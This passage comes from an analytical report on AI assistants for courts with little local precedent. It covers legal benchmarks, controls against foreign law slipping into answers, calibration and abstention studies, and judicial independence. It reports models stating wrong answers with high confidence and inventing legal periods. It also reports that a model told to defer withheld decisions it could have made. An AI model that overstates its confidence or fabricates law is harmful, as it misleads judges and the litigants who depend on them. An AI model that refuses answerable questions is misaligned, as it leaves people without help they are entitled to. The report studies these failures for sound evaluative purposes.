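The 74.5% figure is not an error rate for a court's assistant, because the study deliberately left out the country, which a court's assistant normally has in its hidden instruction. The questions were also bare topics, without the names, places and statutes found in a real case file. The result applies more directly to a judge who asks a public chatbot a question and forgets to name the country.

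### When the question names the country

*CROSSLEX* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested models that were told which legal systems they were dealing with. The benchmark's 6,149 questions on the law of China, California and Germany cover 55 issues that arise in all three places, in contract, consumer, criminal, family and labour law. Each issue has seven sets of facts (385 in all), stripped of any clue to where the events happened.

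In one example, a 16-year-old buys a paid online membership. In China, the contract may be valid only if the child's guardian approves it. In California, the child may be able to cancel it. In Germany, a legal representative may have to consent beforehand or approve it afterwards. A model that has learned only that the law protects minors cannot distinguish between these rules.

The benchmark uses the facts in three tasks:

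- **One jurisdiction.** The question names China, California or Germany, and the model picks the right conclusion for that place.
- **Combination.** Each option gives a conclusion for all three places, and the model picks the option in which all three are right.
- **Matching.** The model receives a pool of conclusions and assigns one to each place. It scores only if all three are right.

The wrong options include reversed outcomes, rules from one of the other places and rules that are too general.

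A correct answer with the wrong authority is of limited use to a judge, so Yang and colleagues also scored the citations. They used a measure called F1, which combines the share of the model's citations that are correct (precision) with the share of the expected citations that it gave (recall):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Their main score, Grounded Joint, multiplies each question's F1 by 1 if the answer is right and by 0 if it is wrong, then averages over all N questions:

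Grounded Joint = (1 ÷ N) × sum of (1 if right, 0 if wrong) × F1

Suppose the expected authorities are two sections of the German Civil Code, and the model cites one of them plus an irrelevant section. Precision and recall are both one half, so F1 is 0.5. The answer scores 0.5 if its conclusion is right, but a wrong conclusion scores 0 even with perfect citations.

| Model | One jurisdiction: right answers | Combination: right answers | Matching: right answers | One jurisdiction: Grounded Joint | Matching: Grounded Joint |
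|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 99.6% | 98.1% | 43.7% | 59.8% | 16.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.3% | 98.7% | 86.9% | 59.6% | 45.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 99.1% | 40.5% | 46.1% | 21.5% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 97.8% | 99.6% | 71.8% | 59.1% | 34.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.1% | 97.0% | 27.6% | 50.4% | 8.0% |

Yang and colleagues read the low matching scores as evidence that models recognise plausible conclusions but attach them to the wrong legal system. That may be true of Claude and Qwen, but it does not fully explain GPT-5.6's results. A model that mixed up two legal systems would usually still get the third right. GPT-5.6 matched China correctly in 47.6% of questions, California in 46.6% and Germany in 50.7%, and got all three right in 43.7%. If those figures cover the same questions, it got none of the three right at least 42% of the time. Gemini's results show the same pattern.

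The low scores are more surprising given how the questions were chosen. A question entered the benchmark only after GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 had independently given the same answer and two legally trained reviewers had then checked it. GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro therefore failed more than half of the questions, even though their immediate predecessors had mostly answered them correctly. Part of the drop may come from answers in a format that the scoring program could not read. A court should treat 43.7% as a reason to test its own model on this kind of task, not as a measure of how often the model confuses countries.

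The same screening makes the scores near 100% higher than they would be on a judge's own questions. Questions on which the three models disagreed were rewritten or dropped, and these probably included many of the hard ones. China, California and Germany also publish a great deal of law, so the benchmark doesn't cover any place with as little published law as the widow's district.

Models also score better on multiple-choice questions than on the written answers judges usually want. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, the best model chose the right option 90.5% of the time, but no model scored above 0.45 out of 1 for factual correctness when writing its own answer.

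Yang and colleagues also added a search system that identified the jurisdiction and retrieved passages only from its law. It helped some models choose the right answer but raised Grounded Joint only a little. Training small models further on the benchmark's own questions improved their citations much more. However, each issue had seven sets of facts, and the researchers separated training questions from test questions by set of facts, so questions on the same issue could appear in both groups. A small model could therefore have learned which provisions go with an issue and repeated them in the test. A court with thin precedent would also struggle to write thousands of checked training questions.

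### Controls, and what gets past them

The controls below follow the order in which an assistant handles a question.

Before any search, the software should set the court, the territory and the date of the events. It can take the court from the judge's account and the date from the case file. The judge should see these settings above the answer and be able to change them, because a local court sometimes has to apply foreign law. Linna and Linna distinguish between which court may hear a dispute and which country's law governs it. For example, a judge in Port Moresby might have to decide a dispute over a contract whose parties chose German law.

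The instruction that names the country needs firm wording. *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization* (2026) includes a prompt for answering Swiss law exam questions. The prompt has a clear instruction to "presume Swiss law governs all queries unless stated otherwise", but it also has one to "integrate non-Swiss legal aspects where contextually suitable". The second instruction may earn marks in an exam, but in a court it would leave the model to decide when foreign law is suitable.

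Naming the place does not give the model knowledge of local law, so the assistant also has to retrieve that law. Curran and colleagues named the city in every question and Alrajeh named the statute, but the models still made the errors described above.

The search should exclude foreign documents before it ranks the results. If it filters after ranking, English judgments could fill all ten places and leave out a local decision ranked eleventh. The filter should use the legal force recorded for each document in the register, not its country of origin, so that it keeps received law. It will still let through local judgments that quote a foreign test, including those that quote it only to reject it. Filtering the collection also does not remove foreign law the model learned in training.

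To deal with rules it learned in training, the assistant should give a local source for every rule it states, not only for every case it names. A second model can split the draft into legal statements and look for a local passage that supports each one. Any statement without a source goes under a heading the judge can see, such as "No local source found". In the widow's case, the sentence about open and continuous possession would go there. Some harmless statements would too, such as the rule that a person who makes a claim has to prove it, and judges will start to ignore the heading if it fills up with these.

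This control fails when the assistant cites a real local source that does not support the rule, which was the most common kind of bad citation in the Colombian study. The danger extends to legal research tools. *Commit or Abstain?* describes a US federal court that in October 2026 reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

Alrajeh recommends checking every cited article against the official text before the user sees the answer, and expects this to expose nearly all invented citations. But the program that scored the study's answers had been given the right article for each question. A court's program won't have that information, so it can only reject article numbers that don't exist and show the text of the others beside the assistant's claims for somebody to read.

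Any foreign material that might help the judge belongs in a separate part of the answer, after the local law and under a heading that names the country. The local part must make sense on its own. Even with that heading, if the local part is two lines long and the part on English law is a page of clear reasoning, the English law will probably shape the judgment. The assistant can reduce this risk by showing only the names of foreign cases until the judge asks for more.

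The last control checks for unlabelled foreign rules. The software sends the model the same question, but names a foreign country and leaves out the local documents. It then compares the conditions, time limits and exceptions in the two answers. Suppose the local and English answers both require open possession without permission for the same number of years. The judge's country may have received or copied the English rule, so the match does not prove an error, but it shows the judge which sentence to check first.

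Sensible rival jurisdictions are the country that supplied the received law, a larger neighbour that uses the same language and, for questions in English, the United States. The software should ask a separate question about each. In CrossLex, models did far better when a question named one jurisdiction than when they had to sort conclusions among three, even if formatting explains part of the difference.

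The comparison will miss rules from countries that were left out of it. It will also miss errors that don't come from foreign law, such as the invented Saudi article numbers. Asking the model whether its answer is local law is not a reliable way to catch these errors. The Courts of New Zealand warn that chatbots may "confirm that information is accurate if asked, even when it is not".

A court that can adopt only some of these controls should start by setting the assistant to its own country and requiring local sources. Setting the country takes almost no work, and requiring local sources is the only control that makes the assistant justify each rule. The court has to test the assistant on local questions to find out how many foreign rules still get through.

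### When foreign authority helps

A court with thin precedent often has good reason to look abroad. Linna and Linna note that judges have to decide a case even when the law has a gap. If local statute, precedent and custom all leave the widow's question open, the judge has to create a rule. Judges elsewhere may have spent years on the same problem, and their decisions set out the arguments on each side. Later decisions from the same country may show whether the rule worked or led to many new disputes.

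The law often allows judges to consider foreign law. Papua New Guinea's Underlying Law Act includes relevant foreign law among the things a judge considers when making a new rule, and South Africa's Constitution lets courts consider foreign law when they interpret the Bill of Rights. *Gilmai v Tol* shows why courts want this freedom. Local guidance on citations invented by chatbots was likely to be scarce because lawyers had only recently begun to file them, but American and Australian courts had already dealt with the problem.

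The argument against offering foreign cases is that they tend to crowd out local sources. *Foreign Judges* (2023), a chapter on foreign judges in Papua New Guinea, argues that they have to give up some professional habits they formed at home, because the country's Constitution expects judges to help undo the wrongs of colonialism. An assistant similarly has habits from its training data, and it can spread them to every courtroom in the country at once. If it offers an English case whenever a search for local precedent fails, it will encourage judges to skip custom, as many Pacific courts already do.

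Excluding foreign cases altogether would still be a mistake. The model would continue to draw on foreign law from its training, but the judge would no longer have the case names that show where it had done so. A better rule is for the assistant to offer foreign cases only when the judge asks for them or after it has reported what it found in local statute, precedent and custom.

### What a judge needs to know about a foreign case

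When an AI assistant cites a foreign case, it should quote the provision that the foreign court applied and put the closest local provision beside it, with the date of each. A judge cannot decide whether to follow the case from its name and a summary of its result. For example, an English judgment that lets a widow stay in the family home may depend on a statute that allows judges to redistribute a dead person's property. If the local succession act gives judges no such power, the English reasoning does not apply, even if the local widow's circumstances are similar. If the assistant finds no local equivalent, it should say so rather than offer a section that only has similar wording.

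Differences can also lie outside the statute that the foreign court discussed. English land law generally assumes that identifiable people own a plot, whereas a clan may hold the widow's plot, with overlapping rights. An assistant can list such differences for the judge to consider, but it is unlikely to find all of them, especially where local practice is unwritten.

The judge also needs to know what local courts have done with the case. The assistant should search local judgments for the foreign case by name and report each court's rank and whether it followed, rejected or merely mentioned the case. One rejection by the country's highest court outweighs several approving remarks by trial judges. If the assistant finds no mention of the case, it should say so and give the coverage figure. Parliament may also have rejected the rule, for example by copying a foreign act but leaving out the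 section the case depends on.

The foreign case must also still be good law in its own country, but an assistant with a thorough local collection may have no up-to-date source for foreign judgments. The assistant should show the date it last checked the case's status or state that it could not check.

Finally, the assistant should explain why it chose a case from that country. *Foreign Judges* suggests that Papua New Guinea recruit judges from places with similar constitutions and colonial histories, and the same test makes sense for cases. An assistant will find far more decisions from London than from Solomon Islands, but for the widow's plot, one from Solomon Islands may be more useful because custom also ranks above common law there and land disputes often depend on it.

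The assistant should therefore list the countries it searched and include decisions that went the other way. If it cites only three English cases in the widow's favour, the judge may think foreign courts agree, even though courts in two Pacific countries ruled for the family. If the assistant chose England only because it had no other foreign cases to search, it should say so beside the citation.

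## Stating what is uncertain and when to decline to answer

Suppose the assistant tells the judge in the widow's case that it is 70% confident she can stay on the plot. The judge can do little with that number because it does not show where the doubt comes from. The doubt could have any of four causes, and each calls for a different step.

| Cause of the doubt | In the widow's case | What the judge can do |
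|---|---|---|
| The collection may be incomplete | A decision on family land may sit in an unscanned file | Ask the registry to search its paper records |
| The law is unsettled | No court has ruled on whether the succession act covers clan land | Hear argument from both sides and decide |
| The facts or the custom are in dispute | Witnesses differ on whether the clan can end her stay | Question the witnesses or call others |
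| The model may have misread a text | The answer leaves out an exception in the act | Open the act and read the section |

A single percentage combines different sources of uncertainty. Suppose the assistant's conclusion holds only if no missing decision contradicts it, the court interprets the act as the assistant does, coastal custom is what the assistant assumes, and the model has read its texts correctly. If each condition independently has a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66%. A judge who sees only "66%" might spend a morning on witnesses when opening the act could rule out a misreading in two minutes.

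The four causes also need different measurements. The coverage audit measures gaps in the collection. Conflicting decisions suggest that the law is unsettled, and keeping rival accounts of custom side by side shows what the witnesses dispute. Repeated runs and a second reader can catch some misreadings. The model's confidence can't replace these checks, because ten retrieved passages don't show how many judgments exist only on paper.

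In *Learning When Not to Decide*, Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish doubt about what a rule means from a lack of facts to apply it to. They distinguish both from a model's confidence in its answer, which can be very high even when nobody has enough facts to answer.

### A poor answer and a good one

The judge asks, "Can the late husband's brothers evict the widow from the plot?" The country, the act and the figures below are invented. A poor answer might read:

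> No court has decided this point, but a person who has occupied land openly for many years generally acquires a right to it, and the Succession Act protects widows. The brothers' claim is therefore likely to fail (85% confidence). AI-generated answers may contain errors and should be verified.

A good answer fills in five lines.

| Line | Entry |
|---|---|
| What was searched | 200 land decisions of the High Court and Court of Appeal, 1985 to June 2026; the Succession Act as amended to 2019; two recorded accounts of coastal custom. Search words: widow, relict, evict, eject, family land, clan land. The collection holds an estimated 40% of these courts' land decisions. |
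| What was found | No decision found in this collection on whether brothers can evict a widow from family land. Section 12 of the act lets a widow remain on "her husband's property" and does not mention family land. The two accounts of custom conflict on whether the clan can end her stay. |
| Rank | The act binds this court and prevails over inconsistent custom. The accounts of custom bind nobody. |
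| Strongest contrary reading | Section 12 appears to protect her if the plot was her husband's property. Against that, the clan only lent him the plot, so section 12 does not apply and custom decides. |
| What would settle the point | A registry search for unscanned decisions from this district; argument on whether "property" includes land held from a clan; evidence from the plot's own village on what happened when a clan last asked a widow to leave. |

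If a collection holds only 40% of the relevant decisions and a search finds nothing, the assistant should report "no decision found in this collection" rather than "there is no decision", because the missing 60% may include one. A judge who writes that the point has never been decided may mislead the next court, and a lawyer with a paper copy of an old ruling can prove the judge wrong on appeal.

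The good answer gives the judge everything the assistant found but declines to predict who wins. It also omits the rule on long occupation, which had no local source. Some questions, such as the deadline to appeal, need only the section, its date and a link, and a five-line answer would waste the judge's time.

An assistant should include its search terms in the answer because a judge may notice that one is missing. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (Corbo, 2026) describes how Kevin Newsom, a US appeals judge, asked ChatGPT about the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" and recommended "full disclosure of both the queries put to the LLMs" and the models' answers. He was comparing this with how judges use dictionaries, since they rarely explain why they chose one definition over another.

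### Whether models notice that the answer is missing

An assistant that searches for sources can wrongly answer from passages that do not contain the answer, or wrongly decline when they do. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) measured both errors on the criminal law of Victoria, Australia, in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*. They started with 100 expert-written questions, each paired with a passage that answers it. Four openly available models then received ten passages per question and had to answer from those alone.

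When the researchers replaced the passage containing the answer and its related sections with random text, the models correctly declined to answer 95% of the time. When the replacement passages were chosen by BM25, the keyword method that JudgeGPT uses, the models declined only 74% of the time. When the researchers put the answer passage back among BM25's other choices, the models attempted an answer 75% of the time. At these rates, if the retrieved text contained the answer to half of a court's questions, about a quarter of the attempted answers would be based on passages that didn't contain the answer, and about a quarter of the refusals would be unnecessary.

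*Beyond Case Law* (2026), which tested models on fire-safety regulations, found that better retrieval improved answers when the right text was available, but that models often gave unsupported answers when the text was incomplete. Courts with thin precedent will often have incomplete text, and better search does not remove this problem.

*Commit or Abstain?* tested the same weakness on American case law. Each question shows a passage from a judgment that cites an earlier case. The model chooses which of five options states what the earlier case decided, or answers "none of these". In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, the researcher replaced the correct option with a similar one from another case, so "none of these" was the right answer. Six text-generating models picked a wrong option in 38% to 86% of those questions. They were mostly vendors' cheaper models, running with little or no reasoning,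 so a court's assistant might do better.

Facts can be missing as well as law. Afane and colleagues wrote 250 questions on unemployment benefits in Colorado and withheld at least one critical fact from 56% of them. Four AI systems that were given the statutes and the state's guidance for officials correctly deferred in only 8% to 30% of the incomplete cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 denied the claim in 68% of those cases, although none contained a fact that disqualified the claimant.

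Telling the systems to defer when facts were missing had a price. GPT 5.2 went from deferring correctly in 30% of incomplete cases to 90%, but its accuracy on complete cases fell from 85% to 68% as it began to withhold decisions it could have made. The researchers got better results by splitting the work into steps:

1. One model lists every requirement in the statutes, guidance and case law.
2. Another checks each requirement against the facts and quotes the passage that meets it.
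3. A third reviews both and judges whether any gap could change the outcome.

This method scored 89% on both complete and incomplete cases. When the researchers merged the last two steps, so that the review was no longer separate, accuracy on incomplete cases dropped to 70%.

In the widow's case, the assistant would use the same checklist to write the "what would settle the point" line, which would cover who gave the husband the plot, on what terms, and whether the widow has remarried. Custom will be harder than unemployment benefits because Colorado has an official guide to the facts that matter, while a court dealing with coastal custom may have none. Afane and colleagues also note that they removed facts cleanly, whereas real cases have ambiguous facts and conflicting accounts.

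### Whether models give the same answer twice

*LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) tested three models on 500 US federal appeals in which one judge had dissented. Each model received a summary of the facts and each side's best arguments, with the names changed, and was asked 20 times who should win. Every available setting was adjusted to reduce randomness. Claude 3.5 changed sides at least once in 10.6% of the cases, GPT-4o in 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 in 50.4%.

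A legal expert compared opposing answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis in either. The model had weighed the arguments differently each time. For a judge, opposing answers of this kind suggest unsettled law more than a misreading. Consistent answers were not necessarily correct either. Claude 3.5 was the most consistent of the three models, but it agreed with the actual court only 53% of the time.

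Those models date from 2024, but newer ones still vary. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) tested Gemini 3.5 Flash on 30 contract questions, asking each one twelve times in slightly different layouts. The model gave the same answer all twelve times on 25 questions, but on four of those the answer was wrong. Repeating a question therefore exposes some errors but not all.

Rewording the question is a tougher test. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) asked 15 models about the ordinary meaning of words in 138 scenarios, phrasing each question nine ways. In 2,061 of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario, the model gave both possible answers at least once. One differing reply out of nine was enough to count, so the figure overstates how often a judge would see the answer change, but a judge's choice of words could clearly change the answer to a close question.

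Legal argument can also change a model's answer, and *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) found that models differ in how far it sways them on hard questions from real cases. Some small models kept their answers, apparently because they had trouble evaluating the competing arguments. A model that keeps its answer after being given the brothers' best argument may therefore not have understood it.

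An assistant can use this variation by asking the question several times, including once as the widow's lawyer would put it and once as the brothers' lawyer would. If the conclusion changes, the answer should say so and set out both lines of reasoning. It should not present the share of runs favouring one side as that side's chance of winning. If a model favours the widow in 14 of 20 runs, its stability is 70%, but that does not mean she has a 70% chance of winning in court.

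### Whether stated confidence matches accuracy

Calibration is how closely an assistant's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose an assistant states 90% confidence on each of 50 questions and gets 35 right. It was right 70% of the time, 20 points below its stated confidence. With only 50 questions, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 81%, but even the top of that range is below 90%.

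An assistant's average overconfidence can hide much greater overconfidence in one area of law. Suppose it states 90% confidence in each of 50 answers, and gets 28 of 30 right on tax but only 7 of 20 on family land. It is overconfident by 20 points on average, but it is slightly underconfident on tax (93% right) and overconfident by 55 points on family land (35% right).

Researchers often use the Brier score, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. For each answer, it takes the stated probability, subtracts 1 if the answer was right or 0 if it was wrong, and squares the result. The score is the average, and lower is better:

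Brier score = (1 ÷ N) × sum of (stated probability − outcome)²

An answer given with 90% confidence adds 0.01 to the score if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, so lower scores are better. The assistant above would score 0.25. If it had stated 70% each time, it would have scored 0.21 with the same answers, so honest reporting improves the score.

*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) gave three public chatbots 60 problems on Indian contract law and asked for a verdict with a confidence score from 1 to 10.

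| Chatbot | Right answers | Average stated confidence | Errors stated at 9 or 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) | 88% | 9.4 | 4 of 7 |
| Perplexity | 77% | 8.8 | 9 of 14 |
| Meta AI | 68% | 9.1 | 19 of 19 |

ChatGPT and Meta AI differed by 20 points in accuracy but were almost equally confident, so their confidence scores would not have helped a user choose between them. One problem depended on whether a 2018 amendment applied to older contracts. India's Supreme Court had ruled on this in 2022 but recalled the ruling in 2024, so the question was still open. Meta AI treated it as settled, with a confidence score of 10. In a problem about a property sale, Perplexity invented a seven-day period for the seller to put things right, although the act requires at least 30 days' written notice.

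The test prompt pushed the chatbots towards certainty by telling them to answer as a senior jurist and give a "definitive verdict". John and colleagues accept that this may have raised the scores. A court that gives its assistant a similar persona could get the same effect.

Overconfidence is also common outside law. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), models from six laboratories gave 167 wrong answers in one set of tests, 72% of them with stated confidence above 80%. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 choose 100 open mathematics problems that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of solving. Its average predicted chance of success was 62%, but it solved only 10%. Letting the model choose favours problems it has overrated, so the gap would probably be smaller on an ordinary set.

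Some models are much better calibrated than others. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, none about law. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103 on the Brier measure, where lower is better, about the same as a human volunteer at 0.105. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random among four options and stating 25% confidence. One of the newest models had the worst score, so a court cannot assume that an upgrade improves calibration.

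Williams found that under New York's court rules, users should understand a tool's "capabilities and limitations", but nobody has published the error rates they would need to do so. A court therefore has to measure the tool's calibration on the court's own questions, subject by subject, before showing judges any confidence percentage.

### Declining the least certain answers

An assistant can reduce its errors by answering only when it is fairly sure. Suppose it answers 100 questions and gets 25 wrong. If it declines the 40 it is least certain about, and 6 of the other 60 answers are wrong, its error rate falls from 25% to 10%. Declining 40 at random would have left about 15 errors, so the confidence scores were useful. However, 40 questions now go unanswered, including 21 that the assistant would have answered correctly.

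Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a wrong answer does *k* times as much harm as an unanswered question, answering everything does 25*k* units of harm, while declining the 40 does 6*k* + 40. Declining does less harm once *k* exceeds 40 ÷ 19, or about 2.1. A wrong statement of law that takes away a widow's land surely does more than twice as much harm as giving a clerk an extra hour of research. *Commit or Abstain?* uses a similar formula but reports no measured value of *k* for legal research, so the judiciary has to choose one and should not leave that choice to a vendor.

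Confidence scores can help determine when an assistant should decline to answer, even when they are inflated. A model with 95% confidence in its right answers and 90% in its wrong ones is overconfident, but a cut-off at 93% would separate them. In a pilot for *Commit or Abstain?*, GPT-6 Luna picked an option on 60% of the questions that had no correct option, with an average confidence of 91% in those wrong picks. Rejecting answers with confidence below 90% still removed many of them. Finding a good cut-off requires questions with known answers, which a small court may have to write.

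Another way to decide what to decline is to compare the answers of two models. On the same test, Gemini 3.8 Flash cited a wrong holding in 18.4% of questions. When the researcher accepted its choice only if a second, much cheaper model made the same choice, wrong citations fell to 9.4%. The share of correct answers barely changed, but unnecessary referrals to a person, where the right holding was among the options, rose from 3.0% to 12.7%.

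The assistant will tend to decline questions more often on subjects such as family land, where the collection is thin and judges most need help. Courts should therefore publish the share of unanswered questions by subject next to the error rate. The assistant should still fill in the five lines for each question it declines.

### When experts disagree about the right answer

Measuring calibration requires a right answer to each question. A question about a filing deadline has one, but in the widow's case two experienced judges could read section 12 differently and both have good reasons. If the model is 90% confident that she stays and an appeal court rules 2 to 1 in her favour, nobody can tell whether the model was overconfident.

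The outcome of a case is an imperfect standard for evaluating the assistant. *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law* (2025) points out that outcomes can depend on appeals, settlements and procedural decisions. The brothers might lose only because they could not afford to appeal. Scoring the assistant against that result would partly measure how well it predicts which litigants have money.

Agreement among models is also a poor measure of certainty. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compared how human examiners and 26 models graded Thai bar-exam essays. On points the grading rules did not cover, the examiners split into a majority and a minority. None of the models reproduced the minority reading, and 22 matched the majority's. A court that asked several models and reported "all agree" could hide a dispute among local lawyers.

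Models can pick up disagreement if they are allowed to answer that they are unsure. Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, asked models and three law-trained annotators to classify the legal philosophy behind US Supreme Court opinions, with "hard to say" as an option. Every model chose that option more often when the annotators disagreed. The task was about judges' outlooks rather than what the law requires, but the result is a reason to let an assistant report that a legal point is unsettled.

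For such a point, the assistant should report the range of defensible answers, with the source for each and what follows from it. In the widow's case:

- If "her husband's property" includes land he held from a clan, section 12 protects her and overrides inconsistent custom.
- If it means only land he owned, custom decides, and the result depends on which account the judge accepts.
- No local source supports the view that she owns the plot through long occupation.

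The last entry matters because it limits the range. An assistant that lists every conceivable reading will never miss the right one, but it will not help the judge. Evaluators can ask several local experts which readings they would accept, then count how many of those the assistant included and how many it added that no expert would defend. The assistant should not attach percentages to the readings. If six of ten lawyers prefer one reading, that 60% measures opinion in the profession, not whether the reading is correct.

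### How readers interpret confidence

Decades of research summarised in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) have found that readers attach very different probabilities to words such as "likely", which can seem safer than numbers. One judge might take "the claim will likely fail" to mean slightly better than even odds, and another might take it to mean near certainty. Models differ too, and "possible" varied most among those tested.

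Signals of certainty also affect readers' confidence in their own decisions. In an experiment with about 200 people, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that participants were more confident in their decisions when the AI's certainty was high, by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. The type of explanation they saw made no difference. The effect is small, but an overconfident assistant would push every judge who used it toward greater confidence.

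Expressing doubt does not always help users make better decisions. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes earlier research in which hedged wording made users less confident and less willing to accept answers, whether right or wrong, and did not make them more accurate. It also describes a study in which showing users the AI's confidence did not improve their decisions, because they struggled with the same cases as the AI. When an assistant is unsure about coastal custom, the judge probably is too, and would be helped more by hearing a witness on the custom than by being told of the assistant's doubt.

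Highlighting the doubtful parts of an answer can make people check it less. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports a large experiment in which marking uncertainty word by word made people agree with the AI more often. Marking uncertain relations within the answer led people to open fewer links and run fewer web searches, apparently because they relied on the markings instead.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) cites an experiment in which explanations alone increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers, while source citations were associated with less reliance on incorrect ones. Judges routinely weigh doubtful testimony, so they may respond differently from the people in the experiment. Still, the results suggest that an assistant should tell the judge what to check. "Two High Court decisions conflict on this section" is more useful than "moderate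 confidence" and leaves little room for different interpretations.

### Warnings that appear on every answer

Developers often put a line such as "AI-generated answers may contain errors" under every reply. Judges are likely to stop reading it within days, although no published experiment appears to have measured this in judges. The line also does not help a judge tell which answers are wrong. If 25 of 100 answers are wrong and all 100 carry the warning, a warned answer has a 25% chance of being wrong, which is what the judge would have assumed without the warning.

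Suppose the warning appears only on the 40 least certain answers in the earlier example. Of those, 19 (48%) are wrong, compared with 10% of the answers without a warning. The judge can now use the warning to tell which answers need a close check and which need an ordinary one. The judge still has to open the sources for the unmarked answers, since one in ten of them is wrong.

A general caution belongs in training and in the court's written policy. Each on-screen warning should state the problem and how to fix it, such as "The 2019 amendment is the latest in this collection; check the gazette." If an answer has several problems, the one most likely to change the result should come first. The coverage figure can stay in the "what was searched" line, where it serves as information rather than a warning.

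Courts should also remove warnings that rarely help. Clerks can record what people find when they follow a warning. If a warning to check the gazette for newer amendments leads to 50 checks that find none, it probably appears too often, and the developers could limit it to acts that parliament changes frequently.

Real examples of mistakes may encourage checking more than either kind of warning. John and colleagues also surveyed 380 Indian law students. Those who had encountered invented citations several times rated their own habit of checking at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for those who had never encountered one. Careful students may notice more fakes, so the survey does not prove that encountering them made students more careful. But a court could easily show new users three or four wrong answers its own assistant has given on local law, along with the source that exposed each mistake.

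## Keeping the reasoning with the judge and the parties

After reading the five-line answer, the judge in the widow's case still has to decide whether "her husband's property" in section 12 includes land a clan lent him. An assistant could write persuasive reasons for either reading in under a minute, and the judge could sign them. The widow and the brothers would then have a judgment without any judge having weighed their arguments.

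### What independent reasoning requires

Judges reason independently when they frame the question themselves, weigh the sources themselves and can defend the result without the assistant.

The wording of a question affects what the search returns. "Has the widow lived there long enough to own the plot?" leads to cases on long occupation, many of them English, while "Does section 12 cover land held from a clan?" leads to the local act. The judge should therefore take the questions from the parties' documents and write them down before opening the assistant.

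Weighing means deciding how much each source counts in this case. The register shows that the act outranks custom, but it cannot show which witness to believe or whether an old judgment about family land also applies to land that a clan lent out.

Judges can test whether the reasons are their own by trying to explain the result to the losing side, and answer that side's best argument, without consulting the assistant. "The assistant's analysis supports this reading" would fail the test, because the brothers cannot answer an analysis they have never seen.

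The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Judicial officer guidelines to support the safe use of AI*, written for courts in the Australian state of Victoria, lists the purposes of written reasons. Reasons show the parties how far the judge understood and accepted their arguments, and they help an appeal court find errors. The commission quotes Justice Gillard, a Victorian judge, who held that the duty to give reasons makes judges turn their minds to the issues. If an assistant wrote the reasons, they might still help the appeal court, but the judge would not have had to think through the issues to write them.

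Judges' own reasons are also an imperfect record of how they decided. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and AI, describes a study of American trademark cases in which courts claimed to weigh up to thirteen factors but appeared to use only two. Removing the assistant would not fix this, but a court can reasonably ask that a human being did the weighing and will answer for it.

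Many judges already let clerks prepare drafts, but under Canadian guidance quoted by the Victorian Law Reform Commission, a judge may not delegate a decision to a law clerk or a computer program. An assistant poses a wider risk than a clerk, whose habits affect one courtroom, because it can give the same poor suggestion to every judge in the country.

Limiting the assistant to research and summaries does not remove the problem. Margaret Satterthwaite, the UN Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, reported to the General Assembly that it is "extremely difficult to draw a line" between tools that assist judges and tools that interfere. Satterthwaite explains in *Artificial intelligence in judicial systems* (2025) that a summary that plays down some of the evidence may lead the judge to disregard it. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary therefore tells judges in England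 and Wales that they must always read the underlying documents.

### Why thin precedent raises the stakes

If forty local decisions deal with widows on family land, a judge can compare an AI assistant's suggestion with them and notice if it is strange. Without such decisions, the judge can test the suggestion only against the statute, the witnesses and common sense.

A mistake also lasts longer. Suppose the judge accepts the assistant's suggestion that section 12 excludes clan land, and a clerk adds the judgment to the collection. The next judge who asks the question gets that one local decision, probably at the top of the results because it uses the same words as the query. The assistant's guess now appears as a judge's ruling with a real citation. Even if the decision does not bind the next judge, it may be the only one anybody can find.

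Agreement between courts also becomes less informative when judges rely on the same assistant. Suppose five trial judges consider the same question independently, and each has a 30% chance of choosing the weaker reading. The chance that they split is 1 − 0.7⁵ − 0.3⁵, or about 83%, and a split shows an appeal court that the point needs settling. If all five follow the assistant, they will probably agree, and their judgments will look like five independent opinions even though they share one source.

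Among the judges Satterthwaite consulted, some from common-law countries asked whether the law would stagnate if AI influenced judgments. Some from civil-law countries, where codes matter more than precedent, asked whether AI would lead judges to follow precedents inappropriately, including foreign ones. In a court with few decisions of its own, the law could settle around another country's past decisions or whichever local case came first.

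The Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice (CEPEJ) advises against entrusting AI with cases that need a new interpretation of the law. Its *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts* (2025) would still allow AI to help find case law. For a court with thin precedent, the advice against entrusting cases to AI covers many of the cases in which judges most want help.

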